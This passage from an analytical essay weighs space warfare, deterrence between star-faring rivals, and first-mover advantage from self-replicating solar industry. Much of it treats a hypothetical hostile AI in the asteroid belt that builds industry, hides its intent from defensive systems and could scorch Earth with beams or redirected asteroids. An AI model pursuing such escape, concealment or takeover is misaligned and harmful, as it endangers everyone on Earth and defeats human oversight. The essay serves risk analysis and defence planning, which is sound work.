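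Numbers are a bigger threat than speed, and Millidge expects an attacker to launch trillions or even quintillions of projectiles. A quintillion one-tonne projectiles at 90% of the speed of light would carry about 1.2 × 10³⁸ joules, which a civilisation with 10³⁵ watts available could supply in twenty minutes. If defenders stopped all but one in a million, a trillion would still get through. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile model, more spending on both sides also produces more hits.

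Millidge argues that the galaxy is large enough to absorb such numbers. A quintillion projectiles spread evenly over a million years would arrive at about 32,000 a second, and Millidge thinks that lasers powered by a single star could deal with hundreds or thousands a second. But a competent attacker would concentrate its fire. The defence therefore depends less on abundant energy than on detecting nearly every projectile and having few targets worth a concentrated attack.

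### Invaders, and how a defender prepares

An invasion fleet is the least promising weapon because it has to stop when it arrives, as Millidge explains in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). Ships that brake with rockets must carry the fuel all the way. To stop from 90% of the speed of light, a ship must start braking with 19 tonnes for every tonne that arrives if its exhaust moves at half the speed of light, or about 2.5 million tonnes if its exhaust moves at a tenth of the speed of light. The ship also points its exhaust at the enemy while it brakes, which may take thousands of years. A magnetic sail could brake against thin gas without fuel, but the drag would make it glow. A fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need much less fuel to stop, but the defenders would have over 22 million years of warning.

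Millidge expects a patient attacker to send small self-replicating probes once bombardment has opened gaps in the defences. The probes would hide, build industry from wreckage and eventually make weapons inside the defender's galaxy, where aiming delays are far shorter. A hostile AI in the asteroid belt would begin at this stage, because it would already be inside its enemies' territory without having crossed a great distance or fought its way in.

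Millidge's defender prepares for this long before a war. It draws hydrogen out of its stars and shares it among billions of habitats, which use it to fuel fusion reactors. The habitats follow random, shifting orbits. The defender keeps spare factories switched off and cold so that enemy telescopes can't find them. Telescopes and probes watch the space around the galaxy, and clouds of dust along likely routes damage incoming projectiles and make them visible. The defender also hunts down any foreign probe that starts to gather resources, and it hides weapons that survive the first strike and retaliate.

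The suggestion to shelter important machinery behind a black hole looks doubtful, because the hole's gravity would bend passing light and focus some of it onto the line directly behind the hole.

These precautions make a civilisation slower and less efficient. Dense clusters of computers can think faster than scattered ones, because signals between them have less far to travel, and collectors around a star waste less energy than a fleet of reactors. A laser gives no warning, so the civilisation can't wait for an attack before it scatters. It has to accept these losses for as long as it has a dangerous neighbour.

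Millidge's conclusion still holds for two equal and well-prepared galaxies after the corrections. Diffraction makes the attacker's best weapon harder to build, the error about Earth changes nothing, and targets that move unpredictably are still protected because the attacker's information about them is old. The weakest point is the assumption that defenders can detect and deflect enormous swarms, which nobody has modelled in detail. Even if some of a swarm got through, the attacker would probably lose more than it gained. An AI that wanted as much as possible of something would do better to use its own galaxy than to spend millions of years fighting over another, but one that valued the other side's destruction for its own sake might still attack.

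### The opposite case: untraceable first strikes

Gwern Branwen's essay *Colder Wars* reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In the early Cold War, some American strategists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. Nuclear weapons made striking first tempting because they could come from many places at once, each could destroy a city, nothing could reliably stop them, and they might land before the victim could respond. Branwen argues that all of these points are truer in space, where an attacker can approach from any direction and there are no mountain passes to fortify.

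The weapons in Branwen's essay are mostly natural objects. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, contains an estimated 70,000 objects more than 100 kilometres across, and an attacker could approach stealthily and send one towards Earth. It could also accelerate a small moon from another star system. Branwen argues that breaking up such a body wouldn't help, because a billion tonnes of shattered ice would still be flying towards New York at half the speed of light.

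That is true only of a last-minute explosion. If defenders first see the ice from a light-year away, their laser beam can reach it about eight months before impact. Any fragment that picks up a sideways speed above about 30 centimetres per second will then miss Earth. Moons also make poor weapons. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to half the speed of light would take the Sun's entire output for about 25,000 years. That would be hard to hide, and a far smaller projectile would be enough. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a paper on the possible misuse of technology for moving asteroids and comets, argues that anyone able to aim such a body can probably also deflect one. It adds that the defender has the easier task, because any path that misses the target will do.

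Branwen also sets out the case for a planet's defenders. They can see ships coming from far away, bury weapons hundreds of metres underground, use the oceans to absorb waste heat, and build bigger lasers than any ship can carry. Branwen thinks that a network of telescopes linked to a massive laser would beat a fleet of ships. But an attacker could also bury lasers in an asteroid and use them to burn up whatever the defenders sent. The attacker could lose every exchange and still succeed if the asteroid lasted until impact. Branwen says it is unclear which side would have the advantage, then assumes that the attacker does. The claim that striking first is advantageous therefore depends on a pessimistic assumption about defence, which Branwen does not establish.

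The argument that a victim may not know whom to blame is stronger. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a victim can find out who attacked. Satellites track missiles from launch, and the mix of isotopes in fallout helps identify the country that made a bomb. A comet from the victim's own Kuiper Belt carries no such signature. An attacker might steal a body from one rival's system and throw it at another rival, so that the victim retaliates against an innocent party. Branwen describes hidden fleets that would take revenge if signals from home stopped, but they would still need to know whom to attack.

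### Whether retaliation can deter an attack

Korhonen is more hopeful about deterrence. An attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every important target, hits them all hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no third party willing and able to attack it in turn. If these have probabilities P₁ to P₄, the chance of punishment is

1 − (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄).

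An attacker that must be right about four independent things to escape punishment, and is 95% sure of each, still faces an 18.5% chance of being punished. If it is 90% sure of each, the chance is 34%. At 18.5%, a strike is worth making only if the loss from punishment would be less than about 4.4 times the gain from success. The loss would probably be greater than that for a civilisation that might lose its home world.

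Survivors of an attack add to the danger for the attacker. If five thousand people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would number seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen gives a figure of little more than 700 years, which would require 2% growth, but either period is short compared with a war between stars. A stronger civilisation may also have set up an apparently weak target as a decoy to find out who is aggressive.

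Korhonen's formula leaves out Branwen's difficulty, because it assumes that a victim who can retaliate will find the right enemy. If no third party intervenes and survivors identify the attacker only one time in ten, an attacker who is 95% certain of each of the other three conditions faces only about a 1.4% chance of punishment. The loss from punishment would then have to be about seventy times the gain from a strike to deter it. This problem doesn't arise for Millidge's victim, which has only one suspect. In a solar system with a dozen rival superintelligences, the victim would have many, and deterrence might depend on who had been watching whom before the attack.

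Unknown third parties make a general rule even harder to establish. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) models an agent that has found another and must decide whether to strike it, cooperate or do neither, without knowing who else is nearby. In one example, the other agent is a known aggressor. Over three steps of the model, striking it gives an expected survival of 2.63 steps, compared with 1.91 for doing nothing. Without further assumptions, that advantage is guaranteed only if the chance that an unseen party acts is at most about 44.5%. The limit falls to 3.9% over two hundred later steps.

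The reason is that an unseen party might punish a strike and help an agent that held back, or do the reverse. Dam proves that the limit is below one half for every choice, except where an agent knows that all its other options would destroy it. This undermines a general case for restraint as much as a general case for striking first. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments that Dam surveys assume that everyone knows who the players are, an assumption that rival AI systems could hardly make if some of them were hiding.

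### Why the two cases disagree

Distance explains much of the disagreement. Millidge's defender is safe mainly because the attacker's information is old and its projectiles take so long to arrive, and both advantages shrink as the sides get closer:

| Distance | Age of a laser's aiming data on arrival | Drift of a target that changes its speed by 100 m/s | Warning of a projectile at 90% of the speed of light |
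|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 1.7 light-years | 278,000 years |
| Nearest star, 4.2 light-years | 8.4 years | 27 million km | 170 days |
| Middle of the asteroid belt at its closest, 1.8 astronomical units | 30 minutes | 180 km | 100 seconds |

A projectile launched from the belt would almost certainly be much slower and give more warning. A laser there could still be aimed using nearly current information, and diffraction would spread its beam far less. Millidge accepts that attack and defence are much more evenly balanced between neighbouring stars, though with a small advantage for the defender. Anders Sandberg, who studies the far future, drew a similar distinction in conversation with Wiblin. He expects defence to win when the sides are far enough apart, but considers Earth orbit dangerous because everything there is close together and moving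 fast.

Branwen considers an attack on a planet, which can't dodge, while Millidge considers an attack on a scattered civilisation with no centre to destroy. Millidge agrees that planets are vulnerable, because anything on a predictable path is easy to hit, and recommends moving some people into habitats well away from planets as soon as possible.

Preparation matters as much as dispersal. Korhonen estimates that telescopes like Hubble might detect a simple interstellar probe, heading for Earth at 12% of the speed of light, only 12 to 24 hours before impact. Building the sensor networks in Millidge's argument would require an industry in space, which defenders who stay on Earth won't have. Korhonen also thinks that a civilisation confined to one star system may be especially dangerous to others, because it knows how vulnerable it is and may strike out of fear. Owners who kept their AI systems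 on Earth might later be tempted to strike for the same reason.

The argument also assumes that the two sides are equal. The defender's fifty-millionfold energy advantage in the example of the deflected projectile is ample against an equal, but it would not protect a defender limited to the sunlight that reaches Earth from an attacker using the Sun's whole output, which is two billion times greater. Millidge sets aside contests between unequal sides, apart from noting that a young galaxy-wide civilisation would be vulnerable to a first strike. The essay also allows for short wars early in a galaxy's history, when rival settlers arrive at about the same time. A struggle among AI systems leaving Earth would be a war of that kind.

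### What this means for a species on one planet

Wiblin takes Millidge's argument to mean that if people settle the galaxy with aligned AI and then spread out, hostile aliens or distant AI systems probably can't wipe them out. Wiblin calls the present a point of maximum vulnerability, because humanity lives on one planet whose orbit is predictable far into the future. Wiblin still puts the risk over the next thousand years quite low, since no alien civilisation has destroyed Earth in the past billion years. Wiblin also expects that within those thousand years people could put backups of civilisation into random orbits around the Sun.

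That reassurance applies only to aliens. A hostile superintelligence built on Earth would already know where everyone lived, and a billion years without an attack is not evidence of how it would behave. It might also need only years to build an industry in space, so defenders could not count on having centuries to disperse.

Wiblin also infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a settlement phase of a few million years could permanently decide who owns most of the universe. If the same were true within the Solar System, defenders who stayed on Earth would be at a disadvantage. A hostile AI that had spread through the asteroid belt would have scattered factories, early warning and room to move, and the systems on Earth would have to attack it.

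## The case that the first to expand wins without a war

A hostile system in the asteroid belt might not have to fight the systems on Earth. If its industry kept doubling while theirs did not grow, it would eventually have so much more energy and machinery that they could not resist it. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, thinks whoever starts building there first could control the Solar System, even if a rival starts only a few years later.

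### Three stages of competition

Stone divides the contest for humanity's long-term future into three stages. Rivals first compete for Earth, where one might win by controlling the most powerful AI or by mastering self-replicating machines. If nobody wins there, they compete for the Sun's energy, which they collect with Dyson swarms. If several owners remain after that, they compete for the galaxy. Stone guesses that the long-term future is about 70% determined in the first stage and 30% in the second, which leaves almost nothing for the third.

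A thought experiment shows why the third stage matters so little. One player sends a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri to build a swarm there and spread to other stars, while the other stays and builds a swarm around the Sun. The traveller wants lasers near Earth to push its craft and later to slow it down. But the player at home gains energy every year and could block the beam. If it did so late in the journey, the craft would fly past its destination. A craft that relied on rockets would struggle to arrive in much less than a hundred years, and by then the player at home could be launching probes to thousands of stars.

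Stone thinks that work on a swarm could start between 2035 and 2060, and that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build. Kokotajlod, whose own estimate for dismantling Mercury was much shorter, asked where that range came from. Stone replied that it was based mostly on an unpublished model, which reworks a 2013 paper with different materials, orbits and construction times. Stone had not released the model because it was unfinished and because showing that swarms are easier to build than people think might be dangerous. Stone said readers should treat the range as a subjective opinion.

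### From one square kilometre to a swarm

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is about travel between galaxies. Launching the probes requires a large source of energy, and the paper proposes turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm to supply it. Automated machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power launchers that throw material into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors then beam energy back to Mercury to power more launches.

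Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors would take 31 years and 85 days. They assume that a third of the collected sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors. They also assume that it takes five years to turn material into a collector and move it into the right orbit.

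Growth is fast because a collector can supply the energy to launch the material for another of its own size in less than three days. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, each square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts and weighs about four kilograms, and lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules. Because of the five-year wait, power at first grows in five-year steps, which gradually merge into steady growth with a doubling time of a little over eight months.

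Stone describes the five-year wait as essentially the doubling time. That cannot be right, because one square kilometre doubling every five years would grow to only about 76 square kilometres after 31 years. The wait does greatly affect the doubling time, though. If it fell to one year, the same inputs would give a doubling time of a little over two months. Stone thinks that advanced robots might need only days or weeks to make collectors from asteroid material, unless they ran short of supplies such as computer parts or thruster fuel. This is hard to reconcile with Stone's own minimum of 20 years for the whole project.

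With steady doubling, most of the work happens near the end. Armstrong and Sandberg find that most of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four years, and Stone puts the share at 99%. A swarm that is 0.1% complete is only ten doublings from completion, which take less than seven years at eight months each.

Stone also claims that 0.1% of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. That fraction would collect 3.8 × 10²³ watts. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* puts human power use in 2019 at 18.35 trillion watts, so the ratio would be about 21 billion, thirty times Stone's figure. The two figures agree if Stone counted only a third of the sunlight as useful power, and only the tenth of that power which lifts material. Stone therefore seems to be comparing the swarm with human energy use. 0.1% of the Sun's output is only about 2.2 million times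 all the sunlight that reaches Earth. This smaller ratio is fairer if defenders could build as many panels on Earth as they liked.

Heat could delay the disassembly of Mercury. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticises this part of the plan. By a rough calculation, taking the planet apart requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or about 1.4 × 10²² watts if most of the work happens in four years. Even if all the factories were in orbit and the launchers on the surface wasted only 5% of their energy, Mercury's surface would have to be hotter than 3,000°C to radiate the waste heat away, and rock melts at less than half that temperature.

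Stone prefers to mine asteroids, which are cold, have little gravity and offer much more surface for their mass. But the asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass. If the swarm weighed four kilograms per square metre, the belt could supply little more than 1% of a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Building a full swarm from asteroids would require something like the film a thousandth of a millimetre thick that Armstrong and Sandberg consider most likely. The shortage hardly matters for a military contest, because 1% of a swarm would gather over 20 million times as much sunlight as Earth receives.

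Other estimates give far slower growth. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* estimates that a swarm based around Mars would match humanity's 2019 power use within fifty years. Armstrong and Sandberg's machines would pass that level in about eleven years. Both estimates come from feasibility studies of machines that nobody has built, so the doubling time is better treated as unknown.

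### What a head start is worth

In Stone's model, a first mover's collecting area grows to about 80 times its original size after four years and 150 times after five. A rival that starts four years late must therefore invest 80 times as much to match it. If the first mover spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion, and it might not be able to build and launch that much equipment at any price. Stone also shows a first mover with about five times its rival's energy after roughly 36 years, near completion. With a doubling time of eight months, a fivefold advantage equals a lead of about a year and a half.

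For rivals that start with the same equipment and grow at the same rate, a lead of length L and a doubling time d again give a ratio of 2^(L/d):

| Doubling time | Lead of six months | Lead of one year | Lead of five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 64 | 4,096 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Four months | 2.8 | 8 | 33,000 |
| Eight months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 180 |
| One year | 1.4 | 2 | 32 |
| Three years | 1.1 | 1.26 | 3.2 |

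The largest number in the table could never occur, because a full swarm at Mercury's distance has only about 4 × 10¹⁶ times the starting area of one square kilometre. A leader that doubled its swarm every month and had a five-year lead would complete it before its rival began.

Research on automated industry supports the middle rows better than the first. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and more labour-intensive methods, and its central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. At the slow end, the Foundation for American Innovation's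 *The limits to explosive growth* notes that even 30% annual growth, which doubles an economy every two to three years, would be unprecedented for the world economy.

Several bottlenecks could slow this growth. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suspected that advanced chip production would be the main one, but still expected fairly fast growth. Another commenter, discussing *The industrial explosion*, pointed out that a solar-powered factory must first recover the energy used to make its panels. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought the analyses show that such growth is possible but do very little to establish how likely it is. The analyses also describe industry on Earth, where suppliers and repair crews are nearby. Industry in space would get stronger and steadier sunlight, but at first it would have no suppliers or repair crews nearby.

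Being smaller is not the same as being defeated. At a doubling time of eight months, a rival that started a year late would still have 26% of the two sides' combined industry, which is enough if an attacker must spend three times as much as a defender. More generally, let c be that cost ratio and s the defenders' starting industry divided by the attacker's. While both sides can still grow at the same rate, the longest delay that defenders can afford is

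L = d × log₂(c × s).

With equal starts and a cost ratio of three, they can wait about seven weeks if industry doubles monthly, 13 months if it doubles every eight months, and nearly five years if it doubles every three years. If they start with a hundred times as much equipment, they can wait eight months with monthly doubling and five and a half years with eight-month doubling. A large government that can afford such a lead can therefore hesitate for several years, unless growth is very fast.

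Stone estimates that attacking another star's swarm would take five times as much energy as defending it, and perhaps twenty times as much. At the lower ratio, a rival with a fifth of the leader's energy could barely hold out. But Stone assumes that the attacker's information is years out of date, which would not be true of rivals around the same Sun.

### Whether rivals would let anyone get ahead

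Kokotajlod objected that nobody would get a year's lead. Anyone with the technology for self-replicating industry in space could presumably also use it on Earth, so every power that had it would be racing to grow. Waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. No capable rival would allow a one-year gap, because it would be decisive. Binder likewise argues, in an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, that competition makes deliberately slow growth unstable.

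Stone replied that growing on Earth and growing in space are different choices. A country well behind on Earth could put a very large share of its wealth into space while stronger rivals were busy trying to survive. It might already own mines and factories in space, or it might build slowly and in secret. Once it had a swarm, no economy on Earth could match its energy, although Stone would still fear a much more intelligent AI on Earth.

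The objection is strong when the rival is free to respond. It is weaker when the rival's defensive systems have owners who will not let them leave Earth, because law or mandate would hold those systems back even if they saw exactly what was happening. They might grow quickly on Earth at first, but waste heat would limit defenders who cared about the climate to about 85 times present human power use. At one doubling a year, they would reach that limit in less than seven years.

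Growth on Earth could also settle the contest before space matters. Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, and growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

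Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose that two economies start at 60 and 40. By the time the larger has grown tenfold to 600, the smaller has reached only 100, so a lead of 1.5 to 1 has become 6 to 1. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe the years before technology reaches its limits.

Trade makes it harder to get ahead this way, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. To outgrow everyone else combined, a country needs more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could reach about 70% if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output grew eightfold. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything that advanced industry requires, but a country might accept a few bad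 weeks or months when output is doubling every year or faster.

Davidson's main doubt is that latecomers can steal or imitate what the leader had to discover, and that competing American companies would want to sell their AI to factories in other countries. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that even a small country could do it with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or embargoed it. AI systems in a data centre would leak fewer secrets than an industry full of people.

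Davidson even considers a single company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital. If that capital doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. Davidson would bet against such fast growth right after human-level AI arrives, but later judged it more plausible once AI had rapidly improved its own software.

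In a comment on Stone's post, Davidson guessed that Earth has enough room for growth to produce a decisive strategic advantage without anyone going to space. That could be true of economic output, since a better-designed economy gets more from every watt. Energy use would reach the heat limit much sooner, which supports Stone's argument. Davidson also doubts that space is a winner-takes-all prize, because a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the Solar System. But dividing the Solar System in proportion to wealth would still make a temporary lead permanent. Without new resources, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up, whereas a division made while it was ahead would leave it with a larger share of resources for good.

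### Shading a rival and crowding its orbits

A swarm's owner could also take sunlight that a rival was already using. Stone points out that collectors closer to the Sun shade those further out, so each side would have a reason to build inside the other's orbit. They could keep moving inward until collectors would melt or be too hard to cool, and the owner with the best design might get nearly all the light. Stone therefore doubts that several owners could share the Sun for long.

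But shading may help a latecomer as much as a leader. A dark iron sheet that gives off heat from both sides would melt at about five million kilometres from the Sun. A shell just outside that distance would need less than 1% of the area of a shell at Mercury's distance. A rival with more heat-resistant materials could therefore block the light to a much larger outer swarm, and its sheets wouldn't have to generate power. The first to build could keep its sunlight only by controlling the space between its collectors and the Sun, which might require fighting.

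Room for orbits is also limited. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) explains that collectors covering all directions must move at widely different velocities, and that only so many belts of them fit without crossing. Collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun travel at about 48 kilometres per second, so those on crossing orbits could collide at tens of kilometres per second. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that even one owner would have to coordinate its collectors carefully to avoid collisions. Two hostile owners would have to agree on who used which orbits, and the one already there would have much less to gain from agreeing.

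In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss scarce orbital slots as one of several first-mover advantages. An early builder also gets more chances to learn from failure, more experience with robots in space, and material it doesn't have to launch from Earth. Parrack and Davidson also discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, which would leave most other powers well behind from the start.

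### Whether a build-up could stay hidden

Defenders can respond only to a competitor they notice. Stone suggests that a builder might pose as an asteroid-mining company for years. Its collectors might be about a millimetre thick and almost invisible to telescopes on Earth when seen edge-on. The builder could also work on the opposite side of the Sun from Earth, at about the same distance, where the glare would hide it. Stone is only about 20% confident that anyone could do this, and doubts that it would last.

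Even 20% looks high for hiding the collectors themselves. A working collector faces the Sun, and from the middle of the asteroid belt, Earth never appears more than about 21 degrees from the Sun, so a collector there always presents at least 93% of its face to Earth. If its owner made it black to reflect less light, it would warm up and be visible to infrared telescopes. Collectors inside Earth's orbit are edge-on to Earth only briefly, and those on the far side of the Sun face Earth squarely, so a single telescope elsewhere in the Solar System could find them once they covered a large enough area.

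Growth would also make the builder easier to detect. A swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun that already collected as much sunlight as reaches Earth would still need about 31 doublings to capture the Sun's whole output, or about 20 years at eight months each. The builder could hide the swarm for the early years at most, though those are also the years when rivals could catch up most easily.

Another commenter on Stone's post doubted that anyone could even start in secret. Researchers now study robotic mining, power transmission and space manufacturing separately and on small budgets. The commenter likened the gap between this work and a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern gigafactory, and argued that closing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide. The state of the industry supports this, since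 even data centres in orbit, a much simpler project, depend on Starship cutting launch costs to about $100 a kilogram or less, according to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*.

This is a strong argument against a secret project in the next few years. It is weaker once superintelligent systems can do most of the research, and it hardly applies if other people develop the technology openly. In Stone's scenario, AI transforms robotics from 2030, governments build bases on the Moon, and one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining. One of them then starts building solar collectors from its own material, about five years ahead of everyone else. Everyone can see the collectors, but the company can plausibly say they power its mines. With a doubling time of eight months, a five-year lead amounts to a factor of about 180.

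Intent is therefore easier to hide than machinery. This is a particular problem for defensive systems, which may detect a growing industry early but be unable to persuade their owners that it is dangerous. By the time its size convinces them, the industry may be too large to match.

### How defenders could lose without an attack

Defenders who are going to respond should do so early, because the amount of equipment they need rises each time their rival doubles in size. If attack takes three times as much equipment as defence, defenders need only a quarter of the two sides' combined equipment. A modest industry in space that could grow as fast as the rival's might secure that share. If they wait until the rival has grown to 180 times its starting size, then on the same assumption they need 60 times as much equipment as the rival had when it started.

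While they remain on Earth, their position keeps getting worse even if nobody threatens them. Once they stop growing, the attacker's advantage doubles each time its industry doubles. The attacker may also occupy the best orbits, claim the richest asteroids and make it harder for anyone else to leave Earth, for example by filling low orbits with debris. If the owners eventually allowed their systems to expand, the systems might be unable to launch enough to overcome that advantage.

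People could survive such a defeat. An owner with most of the Sun's output could give up a tiny fraction of it to keep Earth warm, and could leave the inhabitants alone. But a nearly complete swarm that left no gap for Earth would freeze the planet without firing a weapon. The defenders could prevent this only by damaging the swarm from Earth.

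## Whether a weapon built in space could defeat a defended Earth

Defenders on Earth could probably wreck a hostile swarm of a few square kilometres, but they could do nothing about one that captured most of the Sun's output. The case against defenders who stay on Earth depends on the size, between those two, at which the swarm gains the advantage. Energy, distance and warning time allow a rough estimate of that size, even though nobody knows what a superintelligence would build.

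### How much power a beam would need

The laser in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* has a beam wider than Earth. A wide beam is easy to make. Because of diffraction, a one-micrometre laser with an aperture of three centimetres would cover the whole planet from one astronomical unit away. A narrow beam is harder, but not very hard at this range. With an aperture of one kilometre, the same formula as for Millidge's laser gives a radius of

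1.22 × 10⁻⁶ × 1.5 × 10¹¹ / 10³ ≈ 180 metres.

The optics therefore don't have to be as big as a planet, let alone as big as those of a laser fired between galaxies. That helps the attacker, because no single solid structure on the scale of a Dyson sphere could survive, according to *Dust to Dust* (2026), a study of what alien megastructures might leave behind.

Power is the main difficulty. *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers* (Hibberd, 2024) examines a proposed array of solar-powered lasers for pushing asteroids away from Earth. An array ten kilometres on each side, as far from the Sun as Earth is, would produce a beam of 70 billion watts, or 700 watts per square metre of array. Hibberd finds that a one-kilometre array would have to stay more than about three astronomical units from Earth for its beam to deliver no more than 100 watts per square metre there, roughly a tenth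 of the strength of sunlight. A ten-kilometre array would have to stay at least 30 to 40 astronomical units away, about as far as Neptune or further.

In the asteroid belt, where sunlight is a seventh as strong, the ten-kilometre array would produce about ten billion watts. At its closest to Earth, the array could focus this power on a spot about 33 metres in radius, at about 2,000 times the intensity of sunlight. The beam could destroy satellites, launch pads and power stations one at a time, but not humanity, because Earth receives 17 million times as much power from the Sun.

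A weapon against the whole planet would have to be much larger. Suppose that one million joules per square metre, about what full sunlight delivers in a quarter of an hour, starts fires and kills people outdoors if it arrives within a few seconds. Earth has about 150 trillion square metres of land, so scorching all of it would take 1.5 × 10²⁰ joules. A beam with a thousandth of the power of the sunlight reaching Earth, or 1.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, could deliver that in ten days. If collectors in the belt supplied 100 watts per square metre, the beam would need 1.7 million square kilometres of them, about the area of Libya. Clouds would absorb some of the light, but the attacker could more than make up for that loss by burning only the places where people live.

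Slowly overheating the planet would take more power still. A beam that added a tenth to the sunlight would warm the surface by about 7°C before climate feedbacks, and would need 170 million square kilometres of collectors in the belt, more than all the land on Earth. The oceans would delay the warming, since the beam would take about five months to heat their top 100 metres by the first degree. An attacker would therefore do better to burn the surface than to heat the whole climate. Even so, a beam that matched all the sunlight Earth receives would use less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a swarm would threaten everyone on the surface very early in its growth.

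### Asteroids that need only a nudge

An asteroid already moves fast enough to do damage. A body ten kilometres across, as dense as the asteroid Didymos, would have a mass of about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If it hit Earth at 20 kilometres per second, a typical impact speed, it would release as much energy as 65 million megatons of TNT, about ten thousand times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

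Changing its course takes very little speed if the push comes early. Ten years is about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds, so for a sideways push to shift the path by Earth's radius, the change in speed must be

6.4 × 10⁶ metres / 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 0.02 metres per second,

or two centimetres per second. A push along the direction of travel can do up to three times better, because it changes how long the asteroid takes to go round the Sun and the error grows with every orbit.

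An attacker could supply this push by ejecting 27 million tonnes of the asteroid's rock at one kilometre per second. That would take as much energy as a large power station produces in five months, which ten square kilometres of solar collectors in the asteroid belt could provide. By this measure, an attacker would need a much smaller industry to use an asteroid as a weapon than to use a beam.

But the calculation applies only to an asteroid that would otherwise narrowly miss Earth, and very few large ones do. If the asteroid would have passed at the Moon's distance, its speed must change by about 1.2 metres per second, sixty times as much. A body on a circular orbit in the middle of the asteroid belt would have to change its speed by nearly five kilometres per second to reach Earth's orbit directly. For a ten-kilometre body, that would take the full power of the Libya-sized swarm for about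 three years, even if no energy were wasted. Passing close to other planets could provide some of the change, but might add decades to the journey.

If changing an asteroid's velocity by two centimetres per second ten years ahead can turn a near miss into a hit, a defender can use a similar push to make it miss. *Orbital Simulations on Deflecting Near-Earth Objects by Directed Energy* (2016) finds that a one-megawatt laser, sent to an asteroid to boil rock off its surface, would push it with a force of about 100 newtons and could deflect any known threat up to 500 metres across in five years. A ten-kilometre body would need about 1,700 such lasers working for ten years, a large project but a conceivable one for a superintelligence that could use the world's factories.

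The less warning there is, the more the asteroid's speed must change, from 20 centimetres per second with a year's warning to about 2.5 metres per second with a month's. The same study concludes that with no more than a few weeks' warning, the only option is a very large laser firing from a distance. If it pushed as efficiently as the small laser, moving a ten-kilometre asteroid aside in a month would take about 26 trillion watts, more than humanity's total power use today.

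### The 1994 warning and the tests since

The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, warned that any method of deflecting an asteroid away from Earth could also direct a harmless one towards it. They thought the second task harder, though not by orders of magnitude. Astronomers then knew of roughly 100 kilometre-wide asteroids that crossed Earth's orbit, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough to use. But Sagan and Ostro estimated that about 2,000 existed, and that someone with a nearly complete catalogue might need only a few years to find a suitable one and send it to Earth.

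Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a natural impact that would disrupt civilisation at one in a few thousand per century, and suspected that misuse of deflection technology was much more likely. They therefore favoured a survey of dangerous asteroids but wanted to postpone the technology until somebody found a real threat. Waiting would add little risk from natural impacts, because the survey would probably give decades of warning. A hostile AI, however, could choose an asteroid with a short flight to Earth, and defenders who had postponed the technology would have to invent, build and launch it during that flight. Sagan and Ostro also asked whether anyone would pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away. Defenders with no mandate in space would not be watching for them either.

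Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that asteroids make poor weapons because they are hard to hide, work only once, and are slow. An asteroid travelling as fast as one of the fastest known would take 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. Most governments would also have no use for a weapon that devastated their own territory. That reason doesn't apply to an AI based away from Earth, and Founders Pledge accepts that the danger may rise if people or AI systems settle the Solar System.

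The analysis also claims that anyone with enough energy to redirect asteroids would prefer beams. This is probably right for asteroids in the belt, but wrong for those that already come close to Earth, because redirecting one takes a tiny fraction of the power of a beam that could burn continents.

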